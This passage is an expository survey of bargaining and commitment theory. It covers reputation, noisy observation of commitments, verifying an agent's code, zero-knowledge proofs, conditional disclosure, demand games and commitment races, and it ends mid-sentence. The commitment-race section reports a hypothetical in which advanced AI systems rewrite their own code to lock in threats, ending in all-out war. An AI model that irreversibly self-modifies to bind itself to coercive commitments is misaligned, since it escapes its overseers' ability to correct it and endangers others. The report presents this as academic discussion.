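A responder that would lose nothing by backing down may still profit if the proposer suspects that it is stubborn by nature. In a single ultimatum game, the proposer must think this at least 78% likely to support a threshold of 8. Abreu and Gul (2000) showed in *Bargaining and reputation* that a much lower probability is enough when the parties can keep haggling. In their model, each side has a small chance of being an obstinate type that always holds out for a fixed share, and everyone else can pretend to be obstinate. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the resulting bargaining to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way.

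Suppose both sides demand 6 of the 10 units, so a side that gives in gets 4, and a week's delay reduces whatever each side gets by 1%.

1. A flexible party that waits another week loses about 0.04 through delay. If the other side gives in during that week, it gains 2. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when the other side gives in with a probability of 2% per week.
2. Both sides give in at this rate. The longer one of them holds out, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate. If the probability started at 1%, it reaches 100% after about 230 weeks, since ln(100)/0.02 ≈ 230.
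3. Neither flexible party expects more than the 4 it could have had at once. Delay uses up the rest.

Suppose one side starts with a 10% chance of being obstinate and the other with 1%. The first side's chance would reach 100% after 115 weeks, when its opponent might still be flexible and waiting for a concession that would never come. To avoid this, the opponent gives in at the start with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't, its chance of being obstinate rises from 1% to 10%, and the two continue as equals. The first side therefore expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, although it is probably as flexible as its opponent.

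Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare. If there are obstinate types with many different demands, the parties' relative patience then determines how they split the surplus. If each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% for one party and 2% for the other, the first party gets two thirds.

### Agents with instructions

Schelling gives two reasons why it might help a bargainer to send an agent. First, the agent may carry instructions that the other side can see are hard to change. A messenger who is too far away to call home before the deadline can't offer better terms than the ones he brought. Second, the agent may have interests of its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a driver can, because it has to consider all its future claims.

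The effect of a publicly announced bargaining policy depends on what the other side can see. A board of directors might publicly order its negotiator to refuse anything below 8, then phone him and tell him to take whatever he can get. The proposer can't hear the call, so its offer can't depend on what the board says in it. The board therefore never earns less by privately telling him to accept any positive offer than by telling him to hold out for 8, and it earns more whenever the offer is positive but below 8. A sensible proposer will assume that the board makes the call. The owner of a software agent can likewise publish its instructions and then override them with a private message.

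A secret promise can similarly undo a public contract that fines the negotiator for accepting too little. If the fine is 5 and the proposer offers 7, the board can secretly promise to cover the fine and still keep 2. The fine has to be larger than any offer the negotiator is supposed to refuse, and it must go to someone who won't agree to waive it.

### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

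People seldom see one another's policies, so they often infer a commitment from behaviour. Attackers, for example, learn how guards patrol by watching them repeatedly. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) asks what happens if only some aspects of the guards' behaviour are visible. A proposer is in a similar position if it has seen a responder publicly reject two offers of 7 but can't see the responder's private deals.

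Even slight noise can matter. The payoffs below come from the economist Kyle Bagwell's example in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, in the version that Turocy (2016) analyzed by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader's payoff comes first, and the action names are this report's own.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader is tough** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
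| **Leader is mild** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader is mild, because being mild earns it 1 more than being tough, whatever the follower does. The follower resists, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its move, the leader is tough, the follower yields, and the leader gets 5.

Suppose instead that the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. Like the simulator in the Commitment Game, a follower who is certain the leader will be tough dismisses a signal of mildness as an error, so the leader can safely be mild. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is therefore the same as the one without commitment, where each gets 4.

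In Bagwell's game, a 1% error rate in observing the first mover's choice appears to destroy the whole advantage of moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome.

In that equilibrium, the leader is tough 99% of the time. A signal of mildness is then equally likely to be true or false, because 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. After such a signal, the follower is indifferent between yielding and not yielding, and yields 49% of the time. After a signal of toughness, the follower always yields. The leader earns 4.99 on average from either action. As the signal becomes less accurate, the leader's payoff falls slowly at first and then drops abruptly.

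| Signal is right | Leader is tough | Leader's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of the time | always | 5 |
| 99% | 99% of the time | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% of the time | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% of the time | 4.5 |
| 60% | never | 4 |

At 99% there is a third equilibrium, in which the leader is tough only 1% of the time and earns 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria predicts the one near the Stackelberg outcome.

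A little natural variety among leaders keeps the signal informative, so no leader has to be mild now and then for that purpose. If 2% of leaders are mild whatever happens, a signal of mildness is right about two thirds of the time, and the follower resists after seeing it. Every other leader then does best by always being tough, which earns 4.98 compared with 4.02 for being mild. A proposer who has met a few soft responders therefore has a reason to check which kind it faces, and a tough responder benefits from that.

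Commitments can keep their effect despite slightly noisy observation in a fairly wide range of games, but not in all of them. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that for almost all payoffs, games with several leaders and followers keep at least one of the outcomes they would have without noise, provided the noise is small. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that the effect is lost when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

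Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, gave a very similar game to students in Berlin and found little support for Bagwell's prediction. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose the tough action in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The students seem to have needed some practice before they trusted a noisy signal, but they didn't learn to ignore it.

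### What published code leaves unproved

A responder can try to avoid these problems by publishing a program that refuses every offer below 8. Anyone can read or run the program, and a rule this short leaves no doubt about what it does. But the proposer is bargaining with whatever produces the final answer, and the code omits three facts about it.

The proposer first needs to know that the published program is the one running. An owner can publish a tough program and use a soft one. A cryptographic fingerprint of the code, posted in advance, shows that the owner hasn't changed the code since, but not that the owner is running it. Remote attestation provides better evidence, because a processor signs a statement of which program it has loaded. The proposer then has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have extracted the signing keys from some of these chips. The parties can also give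 the program to an escrow service, or run it on a blockchain, where many computers check each step. An owner who wants to keep part of the code secret might use a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a hidden program has some property without revealing the rest.

An attestation describes the program at one moment, so the proposer also needs evidence that the owner can't replace the program or go around it. The owner might install a new version a minute later, or let the program refuse 5 and then accept 5 by email. Useful evidence includes a record of who holds the keys for updates, and an enforced delay between announcing an update and installing it. If updates take 24 hours and the offer expires in one hour, the owner can't change the program in time. To rule out deals by email, the owner can lock up the goods or the money so that only the program can release them, or leave a deposit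 that it forfeits if it accepts less than 8 by any route. Like any other penalty for backing down, the deposit has to be more than 7.

An owner can undo a policy by changing its inputs, without touching the code. Suppose the program refuses anything below 80% of the pie and reads the size of the pie from a file. In tests with a pie of 10, it refuses 4. If the owner later changes the entry to 5, the same program accepts 4, and a proposer who suspects this will offer 4. The remedy is to take inputs from a source that neither side controls, with a signature that both can check, and to keep a log. Tests can cover every possible input if the program reads only a price and a cap, but not if a language model reads free text, because the owner could add a sentence that the tests didn't include.

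The outcome also depends on whether both sides see the same inputs. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022), one party claims part of a pie, possibly more than all of it, and the other sees the claim with some error before accepting or rejecting it. If the responder ever accepts in equilibrium, the claimant claims exactly the whole pie, and the responder still sometimes rejects. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pie, the responder rejects about 4.5% of claims even in the best equilibrium. A promise to claim less doesn't help, because it is cheap talk. When the two meet repeatedly and both can see the responder's signal, the responder can hold the claimant to a smaller share by treating a certain reading as a trigger for punishment. When only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky shows that a large class of strategies can't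 achieve this, because the claimant can't tell whether the responder has let a violation go unpunished.

A proposer's doubts about the three facts compound. If it is 90% sure of each, independently, it is only 73% sure that the threshold will hold. By the formula for *t*, it would then meet a threshold of 7 but not one of 8. If it is 95% sure of each, it is 86% sure that the threshold will hold, and it would meet a threshold of 8.

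## Proving part of a policy while hiding the rest

A program that refuses every offer below 8 reveals little beyond the number 8, but other published policies can reveal more than their owners want. For example, if buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller with a cost of *c* posts a price of (1 + *c*)/2. A buyer who sees a price of 0.65 can work out that the seller's cost is 0.3. The next time they deal, the buyer can bind itself to pay no more than 0.31.

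The seller could instead entrust the price to a third party. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) recounts how the poet Goethe tried this. He gave his lawyer a secret reserve price for the right to publish a poem and invited his publisher to bid. If the bid reached the reserve price, the publisher would pay only that price, so he had no reason to bid less than the poem was worth to him. Goethe hoped to learn that value from the bid. But the lawyer leaked the reserve price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much.

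### A commitment that nobody else can read

Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with cryptography. They start from a mechanism, a rule that takes what the buyer reports, such as a valuation, and determines whether there is a sale and what the buyer pays. Buyers usually want to know two things about it: that an honest buyer doesn't expect to lose by taking part, and that no false report does better than an honest one. The seller can prove both without publishing the mechanism:

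1. The seller sends a *cryptographic commitment*, a string of numbers that works like a sealed envelope with the mechanism inside. The buyer can't read the contents and the seller can't change them. She also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the buyer that a statement about the contents is true but reveals nothing else about them. Here, the statement is that the mechanism has the two properties.
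2. The buyer decides whether to take part and reports a valuation.
3. The seller announces the outcome and sends another zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the mechanism in the envelope produces this outcome from the buyer's report.

In the simplest case, the mechanism is a single hidden price. The seller writes the price in binary and commits to each digit separately, using a large prime and two randomly drawn numbers, *g* and *h*, that both sides know. For each digit, she picks a secret exponent *ρ* and computes *g*^*ρ* if the digit is 0 or *h*^*ρ* if it is 1. She sends only the remainder after dividing the result by the prime.

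With a prime of 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, she might commit to a 1 by using the exponent 4. Since 3⁴ = 81, she sends 12, the remainder when 81 is divided by 23. The buyer can't tell which digit this represents, because 2¹⁰ also leaves 12. To open the commitment later, she reveals the 4. With a prime this small, a dishonest seller could also find the 10 and pretend that the digit was 0. If the prime has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the same difficulty.

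The seller can also prove that she knows the exponent without showing it, by a standard method:

1. She picks another random exponent, say 7, and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 2.
2. The buyer replies with a random number, say 5.
3. She answers with 7 + 5 × 4 = 27, which she can shorten to 5 because the remainders repeat every 11 steps.
4. The buyer checks that 3⁵ and 2 × 12⁵ leave the same remainder. Both leave 13.

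The random 7 disguises the 4 in her answer. If she didn't know the exponent, she could prepare an answer to only one of the buyer's possible numbers, and with a large prime she would almost certainly guess wrong. An extension of the method lets her prove that she knows an exponent for at least one of several digits without revealing which one.

Suppose the hidden price is 5, or 101 in binary, and prices can range from 0 to 7. If the buyer reports a valuation of 2, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 3. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 exactly when its first digit is 1 or both of the others are. So she proves that there is a 1 among the first and second digits, and a 1 among the first and third. The buyer learns only that the price is between 3 and 7.

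Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol of this general kind exists for every mechanism. If two mechanisms give the same outcome, a buyer who sees the messages can do only negligibly better than guessing which one the seller used. If the seller departs from the mechanism she committed to, the buyer will almost certainly detect it when checking. Both guarantees assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard and that neither side has extraordinary computing power. Honest users need very little computing power, and the simple pricing examples could run on a smartwatch.

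### What the outcome still reveals

The seller with a cost of 0.3 can now hide her price of 0.65, but the buyer still learns something from the result. A buyer who reports 0.6 and gets no sale knows that the price is above 0.6 and therefore that the cost is above 0.2. A buyer who reports 0.8 gets the good for 0.65 and can calculate the cost exactly.

To keep the price hidden even after a sale, Canetti and colleagues let the buyer pay 1 with probability 0.65 and nothing otherwise. Both sides contribute to the random draw, so neither can control it, and the seller proves that she carried it out correctly without revealing the odds. The average payment is still 0.65, but a buyer who values the good at 0.8 may end up paying 1 for it, which many people wouldn't accept. Repeated purchases also make the price easier to infer. A buyer who pays in 65 of 100 purchases at the same hidden price can estimate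 that price to within about 0.05, and the cost to within about 0.1.

A zero-knowledge proof also covers only the information the prover committed to. A seller can prove that her price is 10% above the cost she committed to, but not that this is her real cost. She would need something like a supplier's signed invoice to prove that.

The buyer in these examples doesn't need to know the price, because an honest report is the best reply to any price. In the ultimatum game, however, a proposer has to know the responder's threshold in order to meet it, so a responder who hides it completely wins no concessions.

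A responder could compromise by proving a floor, such as "my threshold is at least 5", and hiding the exact figure. Suppose proposers believe that the thresholds of responders who prove this are spread evenly between 5 and 10. An offer of *x* in that range earns the proposer on average

(*x* − 5)(10 − *x*)/5,

which is highest at 7.5. A responder with a threshold of 5 then gets 7.5, half as much again as it would get by publishing its threshold. A responder with a threshold of 8 gets nothing and should have proved the exact number. The compromise depends on what proposers believe. If they discover that most responders who prove a floor of 5 have a threshold of exactly 5, they will offer 5.

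### Disclosure with conditions attached

Sometimes a bargainer can't prove a useful fact without exposing a harmful one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. The following numbers are invented to fit the example. A war costs each country 0.1. Country 2 has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that country 2's army is strong.

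Country 1 proposes a split. A weak country 2 would accept 0.2, and a strong one would accept 0.5. Offering 0.2 earns country 1 an average of 0.6, including the wars it would fight against a strong opponent, while offering 0.5 earns it 0.5. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. An attack there would raise country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lower country 2's by 0.2.

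| What a strong country 2 does | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses inspection and fights | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Allows inspection unconditionally | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Allows inspection only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.6 and not to attack | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Without the condition, country 2 does better by fighting. With it, both countries do better than in a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result for parties with the following abilities:

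- They can disclose their private information in a form that others can verify, so nobody can fake it.
- They can bind themselves to rules for acting and disclosing that depend on the rules the others have chosen.
- They can coordinate by using a random signal that they all trust.

In equilibrium, such parties can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan produces them. They are interim individually rational if each party, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it while hiding their information from it. A weak country's wish to pass for a strong one doesn't restrict these payoffs further, because the others can check.

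The theorem doesn't determine which of these payoffs the parties will choose. If country 1 must also give a weak country 2 a payoff of 0.3, equal to its 30% chance of winning, country 1 averages 0.58, slightly less than the 0.6 it had without disclosure. If a weak country 2 still gets 0.2, country 1 averages 0.64.

Conditional disclosure can also save ordinary sales that would otherwise fail. When the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost are both private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a posted price earns the seller 1/12 and the buyer 1/24 on average, and some profitable sales fail. If each side instead reveals its number only to a counterpart who is bound to trade at the midpoint of the two numbers whenever the valuation exceeds the cost, every profitable sale takes place and both sides average 1/12. Whatever their costs, sellers earn the same on average as they would with a posted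 price, and almost every buyer does better.

Rules that depend on each other could go round in circles, with each side waiting for the other to disclose. In the theorem, each party avoids this by checking that the others have chosen exactly the prescribed rule. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that simulate each other and are less strict about the wording of the other's code. With a small probability *ε*, they disclose and cooperate without completing the usual checks, which eventually stops the chain of simulations. An opponent who exploits this can gain at most

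*u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *ε* at 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

An agent that shares its source code may reveal its private information before any condition on disclosing it applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that releases only what their rules allow. They describe all this as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems met in 2023.

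### When each program has only a belief about the other

A bargainer may also learn something about the other side's policy without formal proof, for example by testing a model or knowing which company made it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this partial transparency. Each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the other player might be using. The belief depends on the program the other player actually chose, but may not identify it.

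Partial information about a player's program can be provably useless. Suppose both players can always switch to a program that acts differently without changing what the other side learns. Then the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Knowing who made a model, for example, doesn't help if the same maker could have supplied one that behaves differently.

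Duclaux and colleagues then ran experiments with eight programs in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least *α* to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. The researchers varied this caution level *α* and the share *t* of the uncertainty about the opponent that the program's belief removes.

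With *α* = 0.8 and beliefs based on how programs behave, cooperation appeared suddenly. Every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at *t* = 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. The threshold was 0.14 at *α* = 0.5, while at *α* = 1 cooperation required the other program to be identified exactly. The results for some program pairings assume an answer to an unresolved question about the length of proofs. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

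A similar jump can occur when two parties divide a surplus. If a responder announces a threshold of 8, the proposer's offer jumps from 1 to 8 once the proposer is about 78% sure the threshold will hold. The prisoner's dilemma results don't carry over much further. In that game, cooperating programs have no split to negotiate, and transparency helps both by making betrayal detectable. In the ultimatum game, transparency can also hurt a soft responder, because a proposer who can better tell that the responder is soft can offer less. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem doesn't help predict the split either. In Slepnev's number game, for example, every division of the $10 is already a Nash equilibrium.

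### What to prove and what to hide

A bargainer should usually prove a floor that the other side can accept, or a rule for refusing threats, because the other side can respond by conceding or by not making a threat. It should usually hide its valuation and a poor outside option, because these mainly help the other side work out how little the bargainer would accept. A buyer bound to a low fixed cap has less reason to hide its valuation, since a seller gains almost nothing by learning it.

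Proving a good outside option helps a responder mostly by reducing the penalty needed to back a commitment. A responder who can show that it could collect 3 elsewhere can back a threshold of 8 with a penalty of just over 4, instead of just over 7. Proof of the outside option alone would only persuade the proposer to offer about 3, which leaves the responder no better off than walking away.

Hiding a weakness may fail when others can easily prove their strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, considers a case where country 2 can prove its strength without exposing the weak point. Country 1 then treats a refusal to do so as a sign of weakness. With the numbers above but a 70% chance that country 2 is strong, country 1 would offer 0.5 to a country it couldn't assess, so a weak country would benefit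 from hiding its weakness. Once strong countries routinely allow inspections, a weak country that refuses gets 0.2.

Having evidence can also hurt the party that holds it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents facing someone who would take their whole gain if fully informed. Under fairly standard assumptions, such an agent can do about as well by disclosing voluntarily as by committing in advance to a disclosure rule. But there may also be equilibria in which the agent does worse than if it had no evidence.

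A badly chosen statement can also reveal a weakness. An agent that proves "I never pay a blackmailer more than $100" tells blackmailers that a demand for $99 might work. A seller who proves only that her hidden mechanism is fair may lose customers to a rival who publishes a low price, because buyers choosing between sellers need to compare terms.

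## When both sides have known policies

A responder with a believable threshold of 8 gets 8 because the proposer is free to adapt. Suppose instead that two parties dividing a pie of 10 have each bound themselves to take at least 7. No division satisfies both, so both get nothing, although either would have gotten 7 from a flexible counterpart. Reading each other's policies doesn't help at this point because neither party can change its own.

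If one side commits to 7 out of 10 and the other sees this in time, the other should ask for 3. But if both commit before knowing what the other has done, they risk demanding too much. Theorists model this as a demand game, in which both sides name a share at once and get what they asked for only if the demands total no more than 10. Any two demands that add up to 10 form an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which each side demands 7 with probability 4/7 and 3 otherwise. Both then demand 7 about a third of the time and get nothing. Demanding 7 pays 7 × 3/7 = 3 on average, so neither side does better than if it had always demanded 3.

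### Commitments that may not hold

Crawford (1982) showed in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* how rational bargainers can end up in such a clash if they learn how much they would lose by backing down only after making their demands, as the union leader did in the earlier example. Each then sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, without knowing how much the other would lose by backing down.

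*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyzes a close variant in which backing down costs more than the whole pie with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium, both sides demand a share of (1 + *q*)/2, which is 7 out of 10 if *q* is 40%. Each side sticks to 7 if its cost of backing down is high and backs down if the cost is zero. If both back down, each gets the 3 that the other offered plus half of the remaining 4, for a total of 5.

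- **Sticking** brings 7 when the other side backs down, for an average of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2.
- **Backing down for free** brings 3 when the other side sticks and 5 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2.

Neither side can do better by changing its plan, and the deal fails 16% of the time. They can't avoid these failures by both asking for 5, because either side could then do better by asking for 7.5. That side would average 5.25, since the other side will often be able to back down. Dutta proves that whenever *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

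Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reach a harsher conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, both sides demand everything, assuming that committing has a small cost and that a commitment holds with a fixed probability, however large the demand.

Suppose two bargainers are dividing 10 units, each one's commitment independently holds 90% of the time, and they split equally when both are free to compromise. If one commits to demanding all 10, the other can stay flexible and get 5 whenever that commitment fails, for an average of 0.5. If the other also commits to demanding all 10, it gets 10 when only its own commitment holds (9% of the time) and 5 when both fail (1%), for an average of 0.95. So both commit, and 81% of the time both commitments hold and neither bargainer gets anything.

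Two commitments to 5 wouldn't last either. A bargainer whose rival has committed to 5 can get the other 5 without paying for a commitment of its own. But if that bargainer stays flexible, the rival does better by committing to 10.

In this model, more reliable commitments make conflict more likely, until they become perfectly reliable. Then a bargainer whose rival has committed to demanding all 10 gets nothing whether or not they commit too, so they do better to stay flexible and avoid the cost of committing. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes in this case: two in which one side or the other takes everything, and a third with a high probability of conflict.

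The assumption of a fixed probability matters a great deal, because in many real disputes a greedier demand makes the other side's commitment firmer. Suppose two sides demand 8 and 7 from a pie of 10, and backing down would cost either of them 2.5. The side that demanded 8 could accept the remaining 3 and come out 0.5 ahead. The side that demanded 7 would get only 2, less than the cost of backing down, so it sticks to its demand. The side with the smaller demand is therefore better off when the two clash. Dutta's 2011 paper proves that this effect can remove the risk of conflict completely. It does so if both sides face the same uncertain cost, the cost can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie, and each side gets a slightly noisy estimate of it before deciding whether to back down.

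Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and India's government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could be sure which way public opinion would swing. Rallies and polls soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way.

Commitments that expire can also prevent conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two sides who take turns making offers. Before each round, both can pay a small cost to commit to a minimum share for that round only. They agree at once, and the responder gets the better deal. The proposer doesn't pay to commit because it can protect its share through its offer. The responder commits to a minimum that leaves the proposer only what it could get by waiting. If each round of delay reduces the value of both sides' shares by 10%, there are many rounds, and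 committing costs very little, the responder gets about 5.26 out of 10 and the proposer 4.74. Without commitments, these shares would be reversed.

### When the cost of conceding selects a division

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) assumes that the penalty for conceding grows with the size of the concession. Each side makes a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each either sticks to its own or accepts what the other has left for it. In the simplest version, a side that accepts incurs a penalty of *k* for every unit by which the demands overlap. If both stick, a new round begins, and either can lower its demand without a penalty.

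Suppose *k* is 2 for both, a round's delay costs each of them 10%, and they expect to divide the pie 9 to 1. The side with 1 can do better by demanding 1.2:

1. The demands now overlap by 0.2, so conceding carries a penalty of 0.4.
2. The side that demanded 1.2 would get 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by conceding. Waiting a round for the old division is worth 0.9 to it, so it sticks.
3. The other side gets 8.8 − 0.4 = 8.4 by conceding and 8.1 by waiting, so it concedes.

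This doesn't work from an equal division. A side that raised its demand above 5 would be willing to stick only if the overlap were more than 0.25, but the other side would concede only if the overlap were below about 0.17.

With these penalties, the stable divisions run from 4–6 to 6–4. If *k* is 20 for both, they run only from about 4.9–5.1 to 5.1–4.9. As the penalties grow, a single division remains, in which the shares *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfy

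*x*₁/*x*₂ = (*k*₁/*k*₂) × (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁).

When delay reduces a deal's value at the same rate for both sides, they divide that value in proportion to their penalties for conceding, so a side whose penalty is twice the other's gets two thirds. If both double their penalties, their shares do not change. A bargainer who publishes a large penalty therefore has to expect that the other side may do the same.

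The result requires the two sides to avoid any plan that both would want to renegotiate, which Dutta considers realistic for negotiators who know each other well. Strangers may begin with incompatible demands and lower them over several rounds. The result also requires that each side can concede, even if it loses a great deal by doing so. If conceding were impossible, every division would be an equilibrium, and so would endless disagreement.

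The side that values the goods more gets fewer of them, which can look odd. In an example Dutta borrows, two otherwise identical sides divide 100 chips, each worth $1 to one side and $3 to the other. The first side gets 75 chips and the second gets 25, so both end up with $75.

### The race to commit first

In most of these models, both sides commit at the same moment, but a bargainer would want to commit earlier if the other side could see it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can lead agents to commit before they have thought carefully enough. The argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects others to give in, and gives in when others make credible threats. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other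 does.

Here, an agent moves first if it commits before it learns or works out what the other will do. An agent that fixes its demand at 7 and only then studies its rival has moved first, even if the rival fixed its own demand years ago. More study before committing would help it choose a better commitment, but it has a reason to stop thinking early, because it might also learn that the rival has committed to 7, and then its best reply would be to demand 3.

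Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that rewrite themselves to punish bullies and only later learn about each other. One considers it bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most that each could have gained. Both standards are reasonable, but they can disagree. Suppose the systems divide 10 units and one has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3.33 to the one with limited needs and 6.67 to the other. If each follows the standard that favours it, they demand 11.67 units in total, and each considers the other a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, this kind of disagreement leads to all-out war.

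People rarely fight to the death over such differences, partly because they can't bind themselves so firmly. Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could bind itself that firmly by changing its own code, but is not certain that the problem will be large.

Yudkowsky replied that there is a race to commit first only if somebody rewards the winner. A responder who thinks 5 is fair can accept a demand for 6 just rarely enough that demanding 6 earns no more on average than demanding 5. If the responder does this no matter who committed first, the demander gains nothing by committing first. Yudkowsky expects agents that reason soundly to find some policy of this kind, and doubts that the computationally weaker agent should end up with $9 because it moved first.

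DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answers that such a fair policy prevents conflict only if at least one of two assumptions holds:

- **Nearly everyone adopts it.** Almost all agents capable enough to be in high-stakes bargains use the fair policy, and agree about what is fair.
- **The other side adapts to it.** The other agent sees the fair policy, or predicts it, and plays a best reply.

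The second assumption is awkward for the fair agent, which refuses to adapt its policy to other people's demands because they could then exploit it. Another agent can reason the same way and commit to demanding 7 from everybody. That agent may still lose by doing so, but the fair agent also loses whenever it refuses the demand.

As for the first assumption, DiGiovanni points out that two agents can share a decision theory and still reason differently about a particular bargain. They may start from different beliefs, notice different evidence, or have learned from different opponents. In the demand game, for example, committing to 7 is better than settling for 3 if the other side has more than a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of settling for 3. If two agents each put that chance at 50%, both commit to 7 and get nothing.

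Updateless agents face the same problem. An updateless agent can avoid a hasty commitment by doing what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But it deliberately ignores what it learns about the other side's demand, because responding to it would weaken its position. So two such agents in effect name their demands at the same time, guided only by their initial beliefs.

DiGiovanni also considers a fallback that Yudkowsky has suggested for agents with different ideas of fairness. After a clash, each agent proposes a series of deals that get steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until they reach one that both accept. Some value is lost, but neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand. However, it is difficult to get both sides to take part. An agent that expects its rival to back down anyway may refuse, because a rival that knows a clash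 will do little damage has less reason to moderate its demand. The rival could promise not to raise its demand, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded if the agent had refused.

Yudkowsky's argument gives an agent a good reason not to reward early commitments, but an agent that follows it can still meet another that has already committed. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one.

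### Acting as if one had moved first

Some of the pressure to race comes from a mistake that the philosopher Allan Gibbard identified in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). The paper discusses a rule that tells players to judge each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent had correctly foreseen it. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If both follow the rule, they drive straight on and crash, because each reasons that the other will have foreseen this and will swerve. In the demand game, the rule tells both sides to ask for nearly the whole pie.

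According to Gibbard, the rule confuses two statements:

- "If I am going to drive straight, then the other driver expects me to drive straight."
- "If I were to drive straight, the other driver would have expected it."

In a game of Chicken, if both drivers are rational and know what rationality requires, each can accept that the other will correctly predict their choice. It doesn't follow that the other driver would also have predicted a different choice. If the rational choice is to swerve, the other driver expects that, and driving straight would take them by surprise.

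Gibbard compares this to the case of someone with perfect arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. Before adding the prizes, this person can truthfully say, "If I am going to mark $130, then the total is $130." It would still be foolish to mark $130 in the hope of making the total larger.

The second statement can be true of a leader, whose opponent reads its policy before choosing. But two bargainers can't both be leaders, even if they can read each other's code.

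Gibbard shows why with two robots that play ampeh, a game popular with girls in Ghana. Both robots jump on one foot. Amma wins if they use the same foot, and Akua wins if they don't. Each can see the other's program, and neither can randomise. If each could predict the other in time, Amma would match Akua's foot and Akua would avoid a match, which can't both happen. So at least one must fail to work out in time what the other will do, even though it can see the other's whole program.

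### Committing without looking

If learning about the other side too early is dangerous, perhaps both sides should choose their demands carefully before looking at each other's. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, proposes this for artificial superintelligences (ASI), AI systems far more capable than people. It argues that there is little time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it reads or simulates the other side's commitment, and it can delay doing either for as long as it likes.

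Each side picks a demand close to what it expects the other to consider fair, and adds a rule for limiting the damage if they overlap. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie:

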